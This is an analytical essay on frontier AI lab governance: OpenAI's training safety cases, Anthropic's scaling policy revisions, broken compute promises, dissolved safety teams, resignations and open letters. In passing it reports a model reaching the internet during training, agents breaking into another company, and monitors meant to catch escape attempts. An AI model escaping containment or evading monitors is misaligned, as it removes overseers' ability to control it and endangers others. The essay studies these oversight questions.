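OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September apply the idea to reinforcement learning. The team behind a training run would first write down why the run is acceptably safe and what evidence supports each part of the argument. Several senior managers would then review the document. Each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese summary. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

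A safety case requires the people who want a training run to show that it is safe. A safety researcher who doubts the run then needs only to find a serious gap in their argument, whereas normally the researcher would have to persuade others that the run is dangerous.

Suppose the safety case for a run depends on a monitor catching at least 99% of escape attempts. A researcher stages 200 attempts and the monitor catches 188, or 94%. The safety case has failed, even though she has not shown that the run would hurt anyone. The team must improve the monitor, add another safeguard or persuade the reviewers that 94% is enough.

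The September incident similarly tested a real safety case. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that its monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second seems to have held, since the alert came within 15 minutes. Because OpenAI had written down its assumptions, it could identify which one had failed and what it had to fix before restarting.

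A safety case can also miss a danger. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they want to show is safe. If they leave out something they are responsible for, the safety case won't address the risks it creates. A team that thought of its training environment as a model and a stored copy of the web might not have considered the domain name system. Long also notes that engineers usually focus on harm from intended use. That focus is a poor fit for an AI agent that looks for ways around its restrictions.

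OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet make these arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not how employees or customers use a model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. The stage reviews that OpenAI described in November cover some of what the guidelines leave out.

The standard can differ between stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sealed environments and monitoring because it isn't yet sure how the model will behave. Once a model has access to real systems, its behaviour matters more. A model that tends to exceed its instructions might therefore be acceptable in a sealed environment but not in a product. This would explain how OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra and keep training from the same base model without contradicting itself.

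The head of the research department or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review a training run's safety case. A veto for the head of safety would be a real increase in formal authority, since OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise on releases. But all three reviewers are senior managers, and thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff so that one level of management doesn't hold the power alone. OpenAI also wants the managers who own a run to answer for its safety in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to build good safeguards but could tempt them to play down an incident.

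Outside assessors can check some of the claims. Apollo Research, for instance, is examining whether OpenAI's training has rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether monitors would notice if they did. Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If Apollo finds a serious problem, OpenAI's managers will still decide whether training stops.

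## Do companies keep a safety promise when it becomes costly?

AI companies have kept some safety promises that took a lot of staff time and money, but their record is worse on promises that required larger sacrifices. Anthropic had promised to pause but withdrew the promise before it could require the company to stop, and OpenAI reportedly gave a safety team far less computing power than it had announced.

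The basic weakness of a voluntary promise is that whoever made it can usually rewrite it. OpenAI's chief executive, for instance, can do so unless the board objects. Companies also make these promises before they know what keeping them will require. Anthropic, for example, wrote its first policy in September 2023, when language models did little more than chat.

Suppose a lab promises not to release a model until its filters stop 95% of test attacks, but they stop only 90%. If the lab releases the model anyway, it has broken its promise. If it lowers the figure to 90% the day before release and explains why, it has revised the promise openly. The public gets the same model either way, but after an open revision people know what happened and can object. If the lab had promised only "appropriate" filters, nobody could show a breach even if the filters stopped just 50% of attacks.

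### A promise Anthropic kept

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every model needed at least ASL-2. A model that could significantly help someone with a basic science education make a biological or chemical weapon needed ASL-3, which meant stronger filters against misuse and better protection against theft. If Anthropic could not show that a model fell well short of that ability, it had to treat the model as capable.

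That rule put the burden of proof on the company. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it said that some models had clearly approached a threshold, but tests had not settled whether they had passed it. The models did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high. Anthropic adopted the safeguards in such cases and activated ASL-3 in May 2025. An executive who wanted to avoid the expense could have argued that the evidence was inconclusive.

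Keeping the promise took money and staff. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 security standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Engineers also had to build classifiers, programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic later called the overall cost "reasonable" and said the work went faster because the policy made these safeguards a requirement for launch. This account is plausible, though Anthropic is judging its own policy. Some competitors built similar filters for biology, however, so Anthropic might eventually have built its own without the promise.

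Anthropic also made the standard slightly easier in the month it had to meet it. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with lasting access to the model's weights, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explains in the changelog to a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the weapons threat comes mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that theft by an employee would do little to change this. The reason is respectable, but the timing makes meeting the standard a little less impressive.

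Anthropic had already broken smaller promises. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed several lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists in its public log of changes. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the deadline to six months so that teams would not rush. The three-day delay hardly mattered, but the open revision of the deadline could matter more if models improve quickly, because it allowed three more months between tests.

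### What version 3.0 changed

Version 2.2 began with a commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its most specific clause on pausing covered pretraining. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Once Anthropic had met that standard, this promise to pause mattered mainly for later thresholds, which the company expected to require ASL-4 safeguards that it had not yet defined.

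Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will maintain its ASL-3 protections regardless of what competitors do. Stronger measures, such as security against the most capable state attackers, are now mostly industry recommendations, and the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

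It still promises to delay in some circumstances involving "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
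| All competitors with such models, or close to them, can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor lacks strong protections | No promised delay |

A company with a clear lead can stop for two months and still be ahead, and a company whose competitors are all careful gives up no more for safety than they do. Anthropic has therefore retained its promise to delay in situations where delay sets it back relatively little. It has no such promise for a close race against a careless competitor, when safety staff would most need one to cite.

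The board, not the safety staff, approved this change. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose it, and the board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving it. The trust could not veto it. The same rules apply to future changes.

The chief executive and the officer still make the final decision, but they normally no longer have to tell the board and the trust before going ahead. Under version 3.0, they approve a new document called a Risk Report every three to six months and then share it promptly. The report covers all the company's public models and some internal ones.

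### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answers

Anthropic gives three main reasons for the rewrite. Ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade outsiders that a threshold mattered. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might be unable to implement the hardest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

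Anthropic argues that openly changing its policy was more honest than defining the later safety levels so loosely that it would always comply. Williams and Freund largely accept this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. They reacted badly to the update at first but came to see it more favourably as they studied it. They think Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep it but use an exception to avoid pausing, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

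One argument is that a company has a reason not to declare that a model has reached a threshold if doing so triggers a ruinous expense. Removing the expense might lead to more candid assessments. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models pose them too.

But candour hurts the company less than a pause would. Williams and Freund think the rewrite makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. In the earlier model of management's decision, the promise raised K, which is what a company would lose by defying staff or breaking its word. By dropping the promise, Anthropic took part of that loss once, in lost trust, and lowered K for every later decision.

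Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability. Neither promise would have given a competitor the lead. Anthropic instead publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of ambitious goals, which are not hard commitments, and grades its own progress on them. Such goals can still lead to work. Anthropic says that by April 2026 it had launched the experimental security projects it had set as a goal, and had replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

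### Would a lone pause just hand over the lead?

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

A pause helps only if it removes more danger than it adds elsewhere. Suppose a lab's release of an inadequately protected model would add one percentage point to this year's chance of a catastrophe, and its competitors add three. The lab pauses, and some of its customers and researchers move to less careful companies, which raises the competitors' contribution to 3.4 points. The total still falls from 4 points to 3.4, so the pause was worthwhile even though less careful companies gained. If the competitors' contribution had risen to 5 points, the pause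 would have made everyone less safe. Anthropic's policy does not estimate this effect.

A longer pause should give reckless competitors a bigger advantage. OpenAI complained that its 11-day pause in September 2026 had set it back, but neither that pause nor Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining appears to have let a reckless company take the lead. Anthropic's argument is much stronger for a pause that lasts until one company can defend its models against the best state hackers, which might take years. But the argument is a better reason to limit the promise than to drop it. Anthropic could, for instance, have promised to stop for up to three months while it looked for a fix and published its evidence.

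A pause can also change what competitors and governments do. Williams and Freund argue that it would credibly signal danger and could prompt action on the collective problem. They think a company would not provoke the same reaction by finding unacceptable danger in a Risk Report and then justifying deployment. This seems right, because a company that gives up revenue shows that it believes its own warning. But nobody knows how governments would respond, and Anthropic has some reason for pessimism after years of slow progress.

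The greatest difficulty is that every lab can make the same argument. If three labs each consider themselves the most careful, none will pause, and each will have a public-spirited reason. Making promises conditional on competitors' behaviour is a sensible answer in principle. But Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if there is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors are careful, so one secretive or careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it.

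### Later versions

By July 2026 Anthropic had revised version 3 four times, but none restored the old promise. Version 3.1, from April, clarified that the company remained free to pause in other circumstances. In version 3.4, from July, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment even where no listed promise applies. A safety officer could quote this sentence to the chief executive, but it commits the company only to considering a pause.

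Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4, however, reduced internal access. Anthropic had promised to share complete Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff. It now promises complete copies to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted copies to the rest of that group. The company had about 5,300 employees that September, so 200 would be a little under 4%. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information, which are good reasons to restrict access, but fewer people will be able to notice if a risk assessment leaves something out.

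The definition of "highly capable" also changed. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while other obstacles halved it, progress would look steady and Anthropic would not count a doubling. It reasons that a steady trend gives less cause to expect runaway acceleration. But the same definition determines when the promises to delay apply and when some Risk Reports must go to outside reviewers. A company can therefore change what a promise requires by editing a definition elsewhere in the document, even if the edit has a sound technical reason.

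### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic's old promise had always contained a marginal-risk clause, which lets a company relax a safeguard because competitors already create similar risk. Williams and Freund describe how this clause broadened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From the policy's second version, in October 2024, it applied if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world.

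Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements in that situation, on the grounds that it would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Many readers took the promise to pause as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

Version 3.0 moved the idea from a footnote to the centre of the policy. Anthropic previously started with a high standard that it could lower if competitors fell short. It now starts with a lower standard and promises to raise it if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

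The rewrite did add one substantial check. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high, and an argument about competitors plays a major role in its decision to proceed, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. This gives the trust a veto that it lacks over changes to the policy. The check applies only if somebody decides that the argument's role was "major", and that may well be the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes judgement calls about what the policy means.

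OpenAI set stricter conditions in its 2025 framework. It may adjust its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Competitors' behaviour can also influence a release less visibly. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The framework requires OpenAI to announce a formal adjustment under the marginal-risk clause, but not to announce this judgement. Two advisers could reach different conclusions about the same safeguard because one gives more weight to what competitors have already released.

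### How three companies can lower their standards together

Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across companies. This can happen even if every company stays more protective than the competitor it cites.

In a hypothetical example, three labs each protect against biological misuse, cyber misuse and model theft. Each is weak in one area and strong in the other two. The table shows the share of test attacks each lab requires its safeguards to stop, before and after the labs use their marginal-risk clauses.

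| Lab | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90%, unchanged | 99%, lowered to 91% | 99%, lowered to 91% |
| B | 99%, lowered to 91% | 90%, unchanged | 99%, lowered to 91% |
| C | 99%, lowered to 91% | 99%, lowered to 91% | 90%, unchanged |

Lab A justifies lowering its cyber protection standard by citing B's weak protection, and its theft protection standard by citing C's. B and C do the same in their own strong areas. Each lowered standard is still one point above that of the competitor cited to justify it. But all three labs have now cut two of their three standards, and the share of attacks that can get through in those areas has risen from 1% to 9%.

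Each lab might honestly claim to have added no risk. If people seeking a biological weapon always use the lab with the weakest safeguards, they use Lab A both before and after the change, and their success rate stays at 10%. But if they choose a lab at random, their average success rate rises from 4% to about 9%. A lab that wants to lower its standard therefore has a reason to assume that attackers always choose the weakest lab.

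Even if attackers do choose the lab that is easiest to attack, the other labs do harm by lowering their safeguards. Suppose A later repairs its biological safeguards so that they stop 99% of attacks. If the other labs had not lowered theirs, the repair would have cut attackers' success rate from 10% to 1%. Attackers can now go to B or C and succeed 9% of the time, so the expensive repair achieves almost nothing and A has less reason to make it.

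A minimum safety standard that doesn't depend on competitors would stop the decline. Anthropic has set one for biological and chemical weapons by promising to maintain ASL-3 protections, which is a good reason not to treat version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a complete retreat. Anthropic can still rewrite that minimum, but it would have to do so in public.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

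In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said it would give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. This was unusually concrete for a safety promise, and other teams badly wanted the computing power.

OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute to safety was less concrete than it looked. The 20% applied only to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount stayed fixed as the company grew. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and 1,000 by 2027, the safety team's 20 units would be 2% of the later total. The announcement also set no schedule, so OpenAI could have supplied five units a year for four years, or one a year for three years and 17 in the fourth.

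In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year into the planned four years.

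OpenAI had set no schedule for providing the computing power, so a shortfall after ten months did not strictly prove a breach. But once it dissolved the team, it was much harder to argue that the computing power was still coming. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its research groups, and it could count their computing power towards the 20%, but it had presented that figure alongside a specific team and its leaders. If Fortune's sources were right, this is the clearest case of a major lab failing to deliver a costly safety promise. OpenAI never openly revised the figure, as Anthropic did with its policy.

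Later figures do not show how much OpenAI spends on safety. The estimated 20% computing overhead of its 2026 monitoring is unrelated to the 20% promised in 2023, and the 6% estimate for safety's share of research computing is for Anthropic. To check a promise like OpenAI's, an outsider would need to know what counts as safety work, the total computing power, and how much of that power the safety teams used each quarter.

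### Did companies keep their promises to governments?

Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen on a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, which included testing models before release and protecting model weights. They gave credit for conduct the companies had publicly disclosed.

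OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen got zero. A company with excellent security might publish little about it, partly to avoid helping attackers, and would get no credit, so a zero doesn't mean that a company left its weights unprotected. Some signatories also had little to do with frontier models, so parts of the rubric didn't fit them well.

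OpenAI's 83% score is compatible with its reported failure to keep its promise about computing power, which was separate from the commitments the study scored. The study doesn't test whether those commitments changed what companies did, so a company that already tested its models before 2023 could get a full score for continuing to do so.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, several of which had also signed the White House commitments, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. A few more companies joined later.

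Twelve companies eventually published frameworks, so some signatories failed to keep even the promise that was easy to check. The other promises are harder to judge. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, because the companies used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. They also found that some frameworks had weakened over time. No one can show that a company exceeded a limit it never defined, so it may be impossible to prove that most signatories broke the most important Seoul promise.

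## What do resignations, dissolved teams and open letters change?

Employees who can't stop a company from weakening a promise can still quit or protest publicly. At OpenAI and Anthropic, such protests have had a clearer effect on what employees may say than on what the companies train or release. A reorganisation can leave nobody responsible for judging a model's dangers as a whole, even if the company keeps all its safety staff.

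### Four teams at OpenAI

Since 2024, OpenAI has broken up or rearranged four teams that worked on the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI's mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits everyone.

| Team | Its work | What happened | Where the work went |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI much smarter than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 | Some members joined several other teams |
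| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | OpenAI dissolved it in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left | Other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining the company's mission to staff and the public | OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026 | Other teams; its leader, Joshua Achiam, stayed at OpenAI |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing protections | OpenAI rearranged it in July 2026 and denies disbanding it | Separate leaders for each type of risk |

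OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team days after losing both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Members who moved to other teams could raise problems earlier in a product's development, but each had a new manager with other priorities.

OpenAI's preparedness team mattered most for release decisions. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and reassigned its subjects to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI said it was streamlining before its stock-market listing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and a day later added the company's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported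 to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

The newspaper and the company describe much the same arrangement but disagree about what to call it. The main concern in the original article was that no single team now had an overview of the risks. Suppose a model is slightly below the danger thresholds for both hacking and automating AI research. Two specialists could each truthfully report that the model was below the threshold, although a model with both abilities might break into a data centre and improve copies of itself there. Somebody has to consider the two reports together, and Jain could do so if she has the time and staff.

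It is also unclear whether OpenAI lost any safety staff in the change. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to "staff cuts", while Constantin found that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Safety staff could still produce unwelcome evidence two months later, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. However, the faults they found were outside the three dangers that the preparedness team had covered.

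### Reasons for leaving

Many departures have nothing to do with protest. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, and ordinary turnover of one in ten a year would mean about 12 of them leaving annually. Brundage said he was leaving OpenAI mainly to do policy research with more independence, though he also wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI. According to Engadget, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, and its ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, left in the summer of 2026. Their departures alarmed some observers, but the timing alone doesn't show why either left.

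When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he directly criticized how it was run, writing that its "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had led a safety team there and could see how it fared compared with other teams.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, was much less specific when he resigned in February 2026. Scripps News quotes his letter, which says "the world is in peril", and reports that he had found it difficult to ensure the organisation's principles guided its actions. An outsider can't tell from this which decision, if any, he objected to. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would reward the company for making users more dependent. That is a serious complaint about safety in a broad sense, but frontier safety frameworks don't cover it.

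Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and was not on the safety staff. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* quotes him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners.

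The two statements are consistent if Coxon objects to the race itself. He would then think a lab was acting irresponsibly even if it kept every promise in its safety framework, because the framework lets it build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it.

### Did policy change afterwards?

The most substantial changes came within two weeks of Leike's resignation, when OpenAI loosened its exit agreements and created the Safety and Security Committee, which still oversees its release process. VentureBeat describes the committee as an attempt to address safety concerns that the departures had intensified.

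OpenAI's decision to form the committee can't be attributed to Leike's resignation alone. Sutskever had left too, the press had just exposed the exit agreements, and OpenAI was in a public quarrel with the actress Scarlett Johansson over a chatbot voice that resembled hers. OpenAI announced the committee when it said it had begun training its next frontier model, so it may have planned a new review body anyway. The committee did not reverse what Leike had complained about, since the superalignment team stayed dissolved.

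Later in the month that Sharma resigned, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the unilateral promise to pause. The company must have been drafting it before he resigned. No public evidence establishes that the draft was his reason for leaving, or that his departure made the company reconsider it.

Coxon had asked for coordination between labs and perhaps a temporary halt to improving models. Later in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on pacing the frontier, and the company then delayed pretraining by six weeks. That is close to what Coxon wanted. But Amodei had signed a letter on the same subject in July, and Anthropic had suspended its riskier training exercises before Coxon left. Coxon may have hurried a change that was already under way.

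### Who is left?

If the most worried people leave first, those who remain may object less, even if nobody changes their mind. In an invented safety department of 100 people, 30 are very worried about the company's plans. In one year, 12 of those 30 leave, but only 7 of the other 70. The company fills the 19 vacancies with people who are as worried, on average, as the original staff, so about 6 of them are very worried. The department now has about 24 very worried members instead of 30.

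If staff kept leaving at the same rates, the number who were very worried would settle at about 10, even though three in ten recruits arrived that worried. Management might take the quiet as a sign that its safety work had improved.

Leike and other safety researchers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Daniel Ziegler signed an open letter in 2024 as a former OpenAI employee, and a Daniel M. Ziegler signed another in 2026 as an Anthropic employee. Such moves may leave the industry with the same number of worried researchers but concentrate them in one company. That would help if Anthropic were the lab most likely to build something dangerous, and hurt if OpenAI were.

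The departure of worried staff may not have silenced concern inside the labs. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. Frightening test results can also make staff worried faster than worried staff resign. The commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among his acquaintances at the labs had begun to shift in June 2026, as internal models became more capable and persistent. That is one person's impression, but it is consistent with events that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

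### Should a worried employee stay?

Coxon offered an explanation of why people who fear AI keep building it. In the Turkish translation published in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he writes that many people at OpenAI have not fully absorbed the risks. He thinks people at Anthropic understand the risks well but believe they must get there first because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. He considers this arrogant, because concluding that no better course is available takes extraordinary confidence.

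The belief is somewhat plausible, but it has the same weakness as Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. There will always be a worse competitor, so employees can use it to justify staying through almost anything. Those who rely on it would benefit from deciding beforehand what would make them leave and telling a colleague.

The case for leaving also depends on the job. When a safety researcher quits, the lab gets a little worse at noticing danger but still trains its next model on schedule. Losing a pretraining researcher makes the lab a little worse at building that model, so someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast has a better reason to leave Coxon's pretraining job than Sharma's safety job. Even so, one resignation from a company of thousands delays the lab very little, and safety staff may lose an ally on the training side.

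Leaving brought Coxon a far larger audience than any internal memo could reach. His announcement had more than 115 million views by the time Mills interviewed him. But he can't report on anything the company has done since he left, and his strategy needed other people to stay. He urged researchers still at the labs not to tell themselves that it was all going to happen anyway, and to use the moment to demand different conditions.

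### The price of speaking

Until May 2024, employees who left OpenAI could be barred from criticising it. Willison quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen OpenAI's exit agreement while reporting for Vox. It forbade former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or broke it, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

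Terms that put vested shares at risk if a former employee criticises the company are most likely to silence the people who know most. Someone with $3m in vested shares would risk all of it by publishing one critical paragraph, while someone who had joined a month earlier would risk nothing. Employees who left OpenAI quietly in those years may have had no complaint, or they may have kept quiet to protect their shares.

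Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and should have, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Business Insider reports that Vox then published an April 2023 document bearing his signature, which cast doubt on his claim that he had not known, though he may have signed it without reading every clause. Even if OpenAI never used the power, the threat of losing equity could still keep departing employees quiet.

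On 23 May 2024, about a week after the first Vox story, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing clauses unless the obligation was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes this as releasing a majority of former employees.

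Publicity worked quickly against OpenAI's exit terms. They were hard to defend, and OpenAI could drop them without giving up or delaying a product. A company has much more to lose by holding back a model that customers want, so this retreat is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to public pressure over a launch.

Employees who leave before their shares vest lose them. This is an ordinary feature of pay in shares, but it gives a worried employee a reason to wait. Anthropic required six months' service before shares vested, and Coxon left after four, so he could say he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had also accused, so at least his criticism of OpenAI went against his financial interest.

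### Thirteen signatures

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's memo, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies for four things:

- no agreements that ban criticism about risk, and no retaliation through vested pay
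- a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- freedom to raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- no retaliation against people who disclose confidential information about risk after other routes have failed

The list of signatories is evidence of fear among staff. Of the five who still worked at a lab, the four at OpenAI signed anonymously, and only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name.

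The letter asks for better ways to raise concerns but doesn't describe any unsafe decisions. One of its signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, was blunter in a New York Times passage quoted in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, where he said that OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. Confidentiality may explain the letter's lack of examples, since a former employee with a damning one might have been unable to publish it, but the signatories may also have had few. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as details of safety measures that give no competitive advantage. A company that treats both alike can keep an embarrassing safety failure secret by saying it is protecting its technology.

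OpenAI had met much of the first demand before the letter appeared. The signatories also wanted a way to report concerns without having to trust the company at all, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made only partial progress on this second demand by 2025. OpenAI's 2025 framework did not guarantee anonymity, and Anthropic's 2025 policy sent anonymous reports to a company officer.

### A letter that the bosses signed

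The next large letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had nearly a hundred times as many signatories and the companies' approval. It appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 names, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and had 1,224 a day later. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi points out that this is a request to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to begin one.

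Amodei, Jain and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter. Both companies endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies risked little by endorsing the letter, because its demands are not directed at them, and if those demands were met, their competitors would have to slow down too. The executives may be sincere, but the letter is poor evidence that staff were pushing against management.

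A signed letter can still be useful to staff later. A researcher who wants to delay a training run can remind Pachocki of what he signed. A letter also shows people that their colleagues agree with them, so doubters don't have to wait for someone else to speak first. Google and OpenAI employees stated this aim openly in a separate letter on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes their complaint that officials' strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

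Neither the 2024 letter nor *Pacing the Frontier* says what its signatories will do if they are refused. In the November 2023 letter, by contrast, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. In the earlier model of a release decision, a signature without a threat adds only possible embarrassment to K, the company's cost of defying its staff.

### Counting signatures

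Thezvi reprints estimates by Andrew Trask of the share of employees who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the first evening.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

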